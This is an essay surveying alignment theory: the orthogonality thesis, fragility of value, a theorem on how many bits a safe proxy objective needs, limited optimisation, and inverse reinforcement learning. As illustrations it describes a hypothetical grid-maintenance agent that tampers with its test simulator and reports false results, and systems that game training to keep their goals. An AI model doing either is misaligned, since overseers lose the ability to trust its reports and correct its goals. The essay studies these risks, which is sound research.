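The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar separation for intelligent agents in general. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and by a final goal he means something an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. It also allows for exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

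For example, reversing the sign of a chess program's scoring function makes it try to lose, using the same rules and search as before. Choosing between winning and losing takes one bit, however well the program plays. Nobody disputes this for chess programs, but people disagree about whether it holds for agents that can reason about their own goals.

If the thesis is true, greater intelligence doesn't by itself supply the information that sets a machine's target. A machine might learn exactly what people want, as one more fact about the world, and use it only to predict or manipulate them. Something in its design, training or instructions must also make it pursue what they want. The thesis leaves open how much information this would take, and a separate theorem addresses how many bits an objective must contain.

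Some moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, reject the thesis. They think a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths, much as it would discover mathematical ones, and that recognising them would motivate it to act on them. Intelligent agents would then converge on the same values whatever goals they started with. If this is right, designers need to supply little or no information about which values are good, because the agent would work that out using the same reasoning that makes it capable.

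The argument needs more than moral realism, because an agent might know that an act is wrong and not care. Many realists accept this possibility. Those who deny it often hold that such an agent would be irrational. Bostrom can grant this, because an agent that is irrational in that sense could still be extremely good at prediction and planning. Critics reply that his definition of intelligence is too narrow, since an agent able to question any of its beliefs should also be able to question its goals. That seems plausible, but an agent needs a standard for judging its goals, and the critics still have to explain why every intelligent agent would end up with the same one.

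The values that agents converge on would also have to match the target. If the target is what people would endorse on reflection, moral truth supplies the missing bits only if people would endorse it. Suppose the truth required giving all resources to whichever beings could be happiest. An agent that did this would be morally right but might miss the target completely.

Others expect convergence for practical reasons. Agents that must live among equals do better if they keep promises and avoid needless fights, so intelligent agents with very different goals might adopt similar rules. This would provide some information about how they will behave, but only while cooperation serves their goals. An agent much more powerful than everyone else might no longer benefit from following the rules.

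Intelligence could even make it harder to select a goal through training. A system that understands it is in training, and cares about what happens afterwards, has a reason to score well whatever its final goal, because developers might otherwise change that goal. If systems with different goals all behave the same way in training, their scores carry no information about those goals, so selecting the highest scorers can't supply the missing bits. This argument applies only once a system has long-term goals and plans around its training. Before then, different goals may still lead to different scores.

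## How much must an objective say about human values to be safe to maximise?

If greater intelligence doesn't supply good goals, a designer has to supply them, usually as an objective that ranks outcomes and the machine tries to maximise. Any objective that people can write or train is a proxy objective, which stands in for what they want but differs from it somewhere. Yudkowsky has argued that an objective is safe to maximise only if it contains nearly everything people care about. In 2026, three researchers proved a theorem that quantifies a related claim in bits.

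### A wish for a rescue

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A user who sets it to heads and flips a coin will see heads. The user can also score outcomes and make resets less likely for higher scores, and the pump then tends towards the highest score it can reach. The pump has no mind, so all its information about the target comes from the user.

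In the story, the user's mother is in a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user identifies her body using a photograph and gives futures higher scores the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which gets a very high score. The pump has a button for users who regret a wish, but its settings make any future in which someone presses it extremely unlikely, so a burning beam kills the user before they can press it. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

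A human rescuer would need neither of these instructions, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. Yudkowsky also lists other things the user cares about, such as the mother's health, her state of mind, the family dog, and whether somebody else dies in her place. Any of these could matter, depending on how the pump gets the mother out, and the user can't know that in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than a whole human morality is safe. He adds that this morality has a finite description length, but not necessarily a small one.

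In a note dated May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about the preferences a machine would need, regardless of what it can predict. He rejects the view of some later readers that it predicted machines would find human values hard to understand. His reference page *Complexity of value* (2016) adds that these preferences would need to contain a large amount of data if the designer had to finish the machine without letting it observe people again. A machine that keeps learning from people could receive some of that data later.

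### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky also argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single part of human values can make everything else worthless. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing repeatedly. It might replay one highly optimised experience forever. Another mind might want the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they correspond to anything real, and so produce only the feelings. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

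An objective's complexity is the length of its description, and its fragility is the damage done by a small error in that description. Neither implies the other, which can be illustrated by imagining four employers with different wishes about the forty-switch lock.

| What the employer values | Bits needed to describe it | Value left if one switch is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the setting with all switches up | A few | None |
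| Only one typical setting | About 40 | None |
| Each switch that is up, equally | A few | 97.5 per cent |
| Each switch that matches a typical setting, equally | About 40 | 97.5 per cent |

Evidence that people care about many things doesn't show that an objective missing one of them would be disastrous. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues from complexity alone that a random AI would be very unlikely to maximise human values. That seems right if objectives are drawn at random, with shorter descriptions more likely, but developers choose objectives deliberately. For an objective that is nearly right, the complexity of human values matters less than their fragility, meaning how much is lost when the objective leaves one out.

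### Whether a close approximation is good enough

In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, objects to the argument that value is fragile. She says a slightly wrong description of a good future might lead to a future that is almost as good. She has also argued that if an AI system doesn't take over abruptly, people can keep correcting it. The result then depends on how strongly its errors push the world away from good outcomes compared with how quickly people can respond.

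The usual reply is that strong optimisation selects the errors in an objective. Suppose an objective scores a million outcomes correctly, except for one worthless outcome that it scores highest. A check of one random outcome will find the mistake one time in a million, but a machine that can reach any of the outcomes and picks the highest-scoring one will choose the mistake every time. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the tendency of slightly different value systems to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. If values are fragile in this sense, the argument may also apply to two people whose values differ slightly.

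Whether an approximate objective is good enough depends on how its closeness to the correct one is measured. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile only while someone is defining them, and reasonably robust once they are fully spelled out. Let U be the correct objective, and let W be an error that always lies between 0 and 1. A machine that maximises U + W can lose at most one unit of U, because W can't make up for a larger loss. If losing one unit matters little, the result is good however hard the machine optimises. The objective in the previous paragraph is close to the correct one on average, but its single error is as large as possible.

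Leaving something out of the objective tends to produce the dangerous kind of error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world that draw on limited resources, but the proxy objective includes only some of these attributes. If the proxy always increases with each attribute it includes, and the optimisation settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

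How much value is lost depends on whether the attributes can substitute for one another. Suppose 100 units of a resource can go to four attributes, and the proxy omits the fourth. Each attribute starts with 10 units, which leaves 60 spare, and the machine uses up the spare units before taking any from the fourth attribute. The table gives the true value at each stage under two assumptions about what people want.

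| Units for each attribute | Value if square roots add up | Value if amounts multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 (60 spare) | 12.6 | 10,000 |
| 30, 30, 30, 10 | 19.6 | 270,000 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 (the best) | 20 | 390,625 |

The fourth attribute ends at zero in both columns, but people end up with 87 per cent of the best possible value in the first and nothing in the second. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise note that reaching a final state doesn't guarantee that the state is bad, and they identify when the loss occurs. The proxy also helps at first in both columns, because there are spare resources to use.

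A reply under *On the fragility of values* points out that things nobody maximises can still exist in large quantities. Nobody is trying to produce carbon dioxide, for example, but the modern world makes a great deal of it. An omitted value could survive in the same way if it were a by-product of something the machine pursued. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, because lowering a by-product frees no resources. It does seem to cover many things people want, since a machine could use the same land, energy and matter for other purposes.

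### A theorem about maximisers

None of these arguments gives a number of bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives one from a model with a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward function gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent never sees this function. It knows the probability of every outcome under every policy, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a proxy reward function.

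Both reward functions are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer must also fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The proxy can be handwritten code, a network trained on human choices, or something derived from written principles. In each case, the data-processing inequality implies that a k-bit message from the designer can give the proxy at most k bits of information about the true rewards.

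Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents that have no information about what the designer wants. One of them also knows nothing about the environment. An example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie there. The contemporary value is the best expected reward that such an agent can achieve, and it represents the world as it is before anyone deploys a capable agent.

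The other agent knows the environment perfectly and maximises an objective unrelated to human values, such as the output of an untrained network. It may rearrange the world completely to get a high score. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two values. The theorem doesn't cover agents that deliberately minimise the true reward, which could do much worse than either value.

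Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid works as well as it did before, and code reviewers would probably reject random edits. Suppose the agent minimises outages while passing regular tests on a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it relaxes the limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could fix either problem after noticing it, but they argue that there are too many possible problems to list in advance.

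Let t be the threshold. Let b be the baseline, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that comes with it. The extra half covers negative rewards, which would otherwise break a step in the proof. Finally, let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent that knew the environment and aimed for that outcome would achieve it, averaged over possible environments. If the agent's expected true reward is at least t, then the information in the proxy about the true rewards is at least

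d / a, where d = t log2(t/b) + (1 − t) log2((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Here d is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b. The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent and identically distributed, and the true reward function to be independent of what the agent can attain.

### Why attainability multiplies the bits

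Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which every outcome is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is good, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. We can picture this as each outcome having a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, and the environment allowing only the outcomes with one particular label.

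The designer doesn't know which label that will be. For each label, the agent would choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy already contains a million choices, one for each situation the agent might face. An uninformed choice is good one time in a thousand. If the choice for some label is good half the time, it must contain at least d bits of information about the rewards of the outcomes with that label. Since the rewards are independent, information about one label's outcomes is no help with another's. The information for all the labels therefore adds up to at least a million times d. (If the agent does better on some labels than on others, the total can't be smaller, because d is a convex function of the success rate.)

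With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, d is 3.98 bits. One outcome in a thousand is good, so identifying a good one with certainty would take about 10 bits. The agent only has to succeed half the time, which reduces this to 5 bits, and the designer doesn't have to specify which half, which removes one more. The bound is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

This amounts to writing a contingency plan in which the designer lists good outcomes in order of preference, and the agent works down the list until it finds one it can attain. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will have to check a million entries on average to find one.

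Letting the message's length vary with the reward function, instead of fixing it in advance, reduces the theorem's lower bound on the average length by only about 23 bits out of 4 million.

### How large the bound can get

Half a megabyte is a small amount of data. By the earlier estimate, pass-or-fail scores alone could have supplied up to two-thirds of a megabyte during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. But Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive, and they suggest millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent. The bound can get that large if every outcome is extremely hard to attain, if good outcomes are extremely rare, or if both hold to a lesser degree.

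| Baseline | Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Lower bound at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 40 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 billion billion | 1 million terabytes |
| 1 in 2^16,000,000,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 million terabytes |

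The baseline affects the bound only through its logarithm, so making the baseline a thousand times smaller only roughly doubles the bound. Making the most attainable outcome a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the bound by a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a plan that lists millions or billions of outcomes. For the coding agent, each outcome is a record of all its future observations, including every prompt, data file and log, and they say specifying one might take terabytes. But d measures how hard it is to identify a good outcome, which can take far fewer bits than writing one out. If half of all possible records were good, one bit would be enough to identify a good one, however long the records were. For d to reach a terabyte, the baseline must be about as small as the one in the last row of the table.

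Good records could be that rare among all possible strings of data, because nearly all strings are noise, but the relevant figure is their share of the records that an agent could actually produce. The theorem treats the two shares as equal because it assumes that rewards are independent of what is attainable. The estimate of terabytes per outcome depends on this assumption, which isn't absurd, since a very capable agent might be able to fill its own logs with noise.

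### Independent rewards

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes has the largest effect. If it holds, learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single character in a log file. The blind-search theorems rest on a similar assumption. Here it means a designer cannot state any general rule about what is good.

Suppose instead that people's values were a checklist of 1,000 features that the agent could recognise, each either required or irrelevant. There would be 2^1,000 possible checklists, so 1,000 bits would specify the right one, and the agent could apply it to any outcome it could attain. In general, a proxy can't contain more information about the true reward function than that function's entropy. If any values people might have can be described in a billion bits, then 125 megabytes are enough to specify the right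 ones, however hard the outcomes are to attain. This limit doesn't apply to the theorem because it assumes independent rewards over infinitely many outcomes, which have infinite entropy.

Yudkowsky believes that a finite structure in the brain generates all our judgements, and he warns that patching a wish one case at a time would turn it into a giant lookup table. The theorem instead assumes that no description shorter than the table exists, and it measures the table's size. This gives a reason not to specify values case by case, but it doesn't show that a general description would have to be as long.

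### Rewards and the present state of the world

The theorem also requires rewards to be independent of the set of outcomes an agent could attain, but allows them to depend on which policies lead to which outcomes. Without that dependence, an uninformed policy would do no better than maximising an unrelated objective, so no threshold could lie between the two values.

In the toy case, suppose an untrained policy reaches a good outcome half the time, even though only one attainable outcome in a thousand is good. Ordinary behaviour then has about 9 bits of active information. This seems realistic, since people have spent a long time arranging the world so that it mostly works if nobody does anything unusual. A maximiser with a consequentialist objective doesn't use this information, because it compares outcomes without considering how ordinary the behaviour that leads to them is.

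The independence assumption is less convincing for the set of attainable outcomes. People tend to form wishes about things they can influence, and they build hospitals and power grids that make good outcomes easier to attain. But the same infrastructure makes many bad outcomes easier to attain, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger for a very capable agent.

### An objective fixed in advance

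The millionfold increase comes from the designer having to prepare for every environment. If the agent could first find out which outcomes it can attain and then ask about those, the designer would need to supply only the entry for the label that applied, which takes about 4 bits instead of 4 million. A new situation would require another 4 bits.

Marklund and colleagues recognise that it is better not to fix the objective in advance. They suggest that the designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants. This works only if the agent still accepts corrections to its objective and people can judge the outcomes it describes. In the grid example, an agent that had altered the simulator would show its designer false results. The next section covers how much people's behaviour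 and feedback can reveal.

### Generalising across outcomes

A second theorem in the paper relaxes the assumption that rewards are independent. It divides the outcomes into known categories, so that all outcomes in a category have the same true reward and the rewards of different categories are independent. The bound has the same form, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable category. If a category is much easier to attain than any single outcome in it, the bound shrinks.

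Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping similar outcomes into categories shrinks the factor much. They consider environments where each policy leads to one definite outcome, and assume that similar outcomes are equally attainable. In any given environment, the agent can then attain either every outcome in a category or none. A category is therefore no easier to attain than a single outcome in it, so the factor stays the same.

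Suppose instead that a category's million outcomes are each attainable independently, with a probability of one in a million. The agent can then attain at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, so the factor falls from a million to 1.6, and the bound from 4 million bits to about 6.

Many everyday categories seem closer to this second case. An agent that has to deliver a parcel by noon can't choose the weather or the traffic, so almost any exact record of the morning is beyond its control. But it can usually produce some record in which the parcel arrives on time, because rain rules out some records but makes others attainable. Equal attainability is more plausible when everything in a category depends on one condition, such as whether a particular drug works. Even so, a bound of 6 bits shows only that the theorem no longer rules out 6 bits being enough.

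A designer might try to use this by choosing a very broad category, such as outcomes in which the agent does nothing drastic. Some outcome of this kind is attainable in nearly every environment, so the factor would be close to 1. The designer also has good reason to expect the category to be acceptable, because it resembles the present world. The theorem doesn't allow for that knowledge, since it assumes that every category is equally likely to be good before any message arrives. If rewarding these outcomes is enough to preserve the contemporary value, then an objective that contains no information from the designer is already safe, so there is no gap between the two values and the theorem doesn't apply.

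"Drastic" is hard to define because most physical differences between two outcomes don't matter to people, but a few matter enormously. A missing person is a smaller physical change than a fallen forest, but can matter more. Any definition that accounts for this contains information about human values. A definition without that information groups terrible outcomes with harmless ones, and a maximiser has no reason to prefer the harmless ones. An agent rewarded for keeping its activity log empty, for instance, might take drastic steps to prevent anyone from ever writing in it.

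Such an objective would also achieve little on its own, because the world would stay roughly as it was. A designer could add it as a limit on an agent that pursues some other task, but the agent would then search for outcomes that do well on the task and only just count as undrastic. I think the disagreement over the theorem is mostly about whether some category is easy to attain, contains only acceptable outcomes and can be described briefly. The theorem can't settle that, because it takes the categories as given.

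### Limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that don't maximise fully. The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true rewards. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λf), where f is the policy's expected proxy reward. At λ = 0 it behaves like an uninformed agent, and as λ increases it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward.

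By the theorem, for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information about the true rewards, and a λ above zero, for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only other condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, with η small enough to keep the information below the limit. As λ rises from zero, expected true reward initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies, so if that variance is positive, some small amount of optimisation must help.

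The improvement may be tiny. Suppose half of the starting policies have a true value of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, so the variance is 0.01. With η and λ both equal to 0.1, the expected reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.5001. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so it doesn't show that any particular reward model will help, or when to stop optimising.

An invented example illustrates why stopping early can work. An agent has a million policies with an average true reward of 0.5. One of them exploits a loophole, which gives it the highest proxy reward and a true reward of 0. The proxy is otherwise a fair guide, and the other policies with high proxy rewards have an average true reward of 0.8. The agent picks at random from some number of the policies with the highest proxy rewards.

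| Policies the agent picks from | Bits of selection | Chance of picking the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| Top 10,000 | 6.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.80 |
| Top 10 | 16.6 | 1 in 10 | 0.72 |
| Top 1 | 19.9 | Certain | 0 |

This agent is a quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that Marklund and colleagues cite as one way to limit optimisation. Choosing from the top 1 per cent of ordinary policies makes any event at most 100 times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour, so disasters that were rare enough under ordinary behaviour stay rare, even if the designer hasn't identified them.

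The Outcome Pump can work in a similar way. If the user sets it to reset unless the mother is outside, it produces a random draw from the futures in which she gets out. Suppose firefighters would rescue her in one future in 100, and an explosion would throw her clear in one future in 10 million. The rescue is then 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. In Yudkowsky's version, the user rewards distance, which favours the explosion. The simpler setting still isn't safe, since the most likely way for her to leave a burning building might be on a stretcher after she has died. But this setting produces only the kinds of accident that were reasonably likely to happen anyway.

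Limited optimisation can therefore make up for some of the information the objective lacks, because the agent stays close to behaviour that is already fairly good. This works less well the more unusual the goal is. If ordinary policies would cure a disease with probability 2^−100, making a cure likely takes about 100 bits of selection, and that much selection could also make an equally improbable disaster likely. To rule out those disasters, the designer would have to supply more information about what people value.

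Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its pre-trained version during reinforcement learning and by stopping training early, as Marklund and colleagues discuss. Developers then usually deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly maximising any reward while people use it. Marklund and colleagues note that some researchers worry such a model could still behave as though it were maximising one, and they leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

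## Can human values be recovered from behaviour and feedback?

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer what people value from what they do, which might help a designer who can't write those values down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, and the learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes the policy and looks for the reward function.

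Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000 and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe another trivial solution, which gives a positive reward to whatever the person did and zero to everything else. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin, but nothing in the behaviour shows that this function is the right one.

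### An unknown planner

These results assume that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as produced by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Their learner is given the exact policy, but not the reward function or the planner.

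The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any pair, some planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

Suppose a visitor chooses between two doors and wants to reach either the left room or the right room. There are only four possible planners.

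| Planner | Wants the left room | Wants the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Opens left | Opens right |
| Anti-rational | Opens right | Opens left |
| Always left | Opens left | Opens left |
| Always right | Opens right | Opens right |

She opens the left door. Four of the eight combinations of planner and reward fit this, two in which she wants the left room and two in which she wants the right. If all eight were equally likely beforehand, the chance that she wants the left room is still one half. The same holds for any number of doors. If every planner is equally likely, every reward function leads to every policy equally often, and the mutual information between behaviour and reward is zero. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Wolpert and Macready's theorem for search.

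Suppose the learner knows that she is either always rational or always anti-rational, and watches her choose at forty pairs of doors. Only two lists of wishes remain possible, the one that matches her choices and its opposite. The learner has gained 39 of the 40 bits, but if it picks the wrong list it will get every door wrong. One reliable fact about any single wish would show which list is right. If the learner must also allow for a planner that makes those forty choices whatever her wishes are, all 2^40 lists remain possible.

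Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show how badly a machine could do when observing people doesn't settle what their reward function is. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function that observation can't rule out and for which the policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

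### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's behaviour does not recover their values, even though a preference for short descriptions gets around many no-free-lunch results.

Applying a planner to a reward function takes a short program, and the result is the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. But short programs can also turn the policy into three useless pairs:

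- a planner with the policy built in, and a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does.

All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length. Reversing both halves of the intended pair also gives a pair that predicts the same acts and is only two minus signs longer, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

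Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of someone's behaviour is a million bits, and that each useless pair takes at most 300 bits more. If the intended pair takes 1,001,000 bits, a learner that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit will give each useless pair at least 2^700 times the probability of the intended one.

The argument works only in a programming language where these operations are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the intended pair as "0", but they would have to know the pair first.

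The claim that the intended pair is longer than the useless ones is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how much detail the intended pair must contain. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the pair would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If several ways of dividing behaviour into wishes and mistakes are defensible, choosing one requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

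Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't rule out the opposite reward function. The conjecture affects how much information is missing more than whether any is missing. Ruling out the opposite function takes about one bit, but settling every judgement about bias could take many more, a number Armstrong and Mindermann don't estimate.

Under the theorem, a good model of a person's behaviour can still contain her goals. The shortest program that predicts her might well work by computing what would serve her goals. The first useless pair then includes those goals as part of the planner, and a preference for short descriptions doesn't lead the learner to separate them out.

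Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable planning, and that these can't come from observation alone. They add that people must already share some such assumptions, because people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

### Assumptions about how people plan

Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but make random errors. This assumption excludes the anti-rational planner and the one with the behaviour built in, but it works badly when errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes random errors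 can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that wrongly attributes the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so the student can do it again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small mazes with rewards in seven squares. Six made no random errors. One of these planned perfectly, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or impatient in one of two ways. The other six were the same demonstrators with random errors added. They used the network to infer the rewards, then measured how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

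| How the learner models the demonstrator | Reward earned, no random errors | Reward earned, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to plan with random errors | 75% | 85% |
| Network that first studies tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near perfect planning, then adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that adapts with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
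| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Each figure is a share of the maximum reward, averaged over six demonstrators. The fifth row is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice, because its network learned almost nothing about the goals yet predicted behaviour better than the version that started near perfect planning. When the researchers moved the walls and tested predictions of the perfect demonstrator's next move, the fifth-row network was right 72 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the other version.

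The third and fourth rows show how a modest assumption can fix this. One network had 7,000 examples in which the rewards were known, and the other relied only on the assumption that demonstrators were roughly competent. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network was much larger than the gain from learning biases. That is true for the demonstrators without random errors, but for the others the gain was larger. The experiment also relied on each demonstrator planning in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases for different tasks. They did not test the method on people.

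A known bias can make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can move up or down to reach one of two rewards, but there is a hole nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist heads for the reward she prefers despite the risk, so a learner who knows she is optimistic gains one bit about which reward that is.

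People also leave evidence of their wishes in the way they arrange their surroundings. Rohin Shah and others explored this in *Preferences implicit in the state of the world*, a 2019 paper cited by *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021). Suppose a vase has stood in a busy hall for a year. It might have a 1 per cent chance of still being intact if nobody cared about it, and a 90 per cent chance if people took care to avoid it. Finding it intact therefore makes the odds that people care 90 times higher. A machine can collect a great deal of such evidence without watching anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because people who wanted to break the vase and always failed would also have left it intact. But to rule that out, the learner needs only to assume that people tend to get what they try for.

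### When ambiguity is harmless

Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even if the learner knows exactly how the person plans. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward function partially identifiable in such cases. They treat the ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result.

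Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Over an infinite sequence of steps, the potential added when the agent enters a state cancels when it leaves, so the discounted additions sum to −Φ(start) whatever route the agent takes.

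Skalse and colleagues show that knowing all the optimal actions in every state narrows the possible reward functions to those that make these actions optimal. A machine that only has to act optimally in the same environment doesn't need to know which of these reward functions is the correct one.

People's errors can reveal more than perfect choices do. Suppose a judge prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a machine must choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. If the judge never errs, the machine learns only the order and can't tell which option is better. Now suppose the judge errs more often the closer two outcomes are in value, following a standard formula. If she picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 95 per cent of the time, the gaps are about 1 and 3 units, so B is better than the coin flip by one unit. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends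 on unlimited data and on errors that follow the formula exactly.

Harmless ambiguity about a person's reward function can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a courier takes a river road that floods on half of all days, rather than a hill road worth 0. One reward function gives her 1 for taking the river road, whether or not it is flooded. Another gives her 3 if it is clear and −1 if it is flooded. Both average 1, so both predict that she will take the river road. If the road starts to flood on nine days in ten, the first average stays at 1 but the second falls to −0.6. If the second function is the correct one, the courier would switch to the hill road, but a machine that had learned the first would keep using the river road.

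Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if the consequences of some actions change, then for any choice of average rewards for those actions, some reward function assigns those rewards and still fits all the original data. A reward learned in a simulator may therefore give no guarantee in a real environment that behaves slightly differently. The theorem applies only if rewards can depend on the state that follows an action. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action are still ambiguous.

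### Watching people in several environments

Cao and colleagues calculate how much ambiguity is left in that simpler case. Their agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it takes every action with some probability. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 numbers. The policy gives the probabilities of the 4 actions in each state. These must add up to 1, so the policy fixes 3 numbers per state, or 30 in total. The other 10 remain free, one for each state, and correspond to how much the agent values being in that state.

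The ambiguity arises because an action can be worth taking for its own sake or for what it leads to. Someone who walks to a café every morning may enjoy the walk or the coffee. If the café closes and she still walks there, she probably enjoys the walk. Watching someone with the same tastes who cares much less about the future would also help, since that person would walk to a distant café only if they enjoyed the walk.

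Cao and colleagues prove that two suitably different environments or discount rates are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. In the example, the two policies give 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. If the environments are too similar, some equations are nearly redundant, so a small error in the observed policies can cause a large error in the recovered rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two experts with different environments and extends the analysis to three experts.

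These results assume that the learner knows how the agent plans. A rational agent and an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward function would act identically in every environment, so observing behaviour in new environments can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as the main difference between their problem and the older ones.

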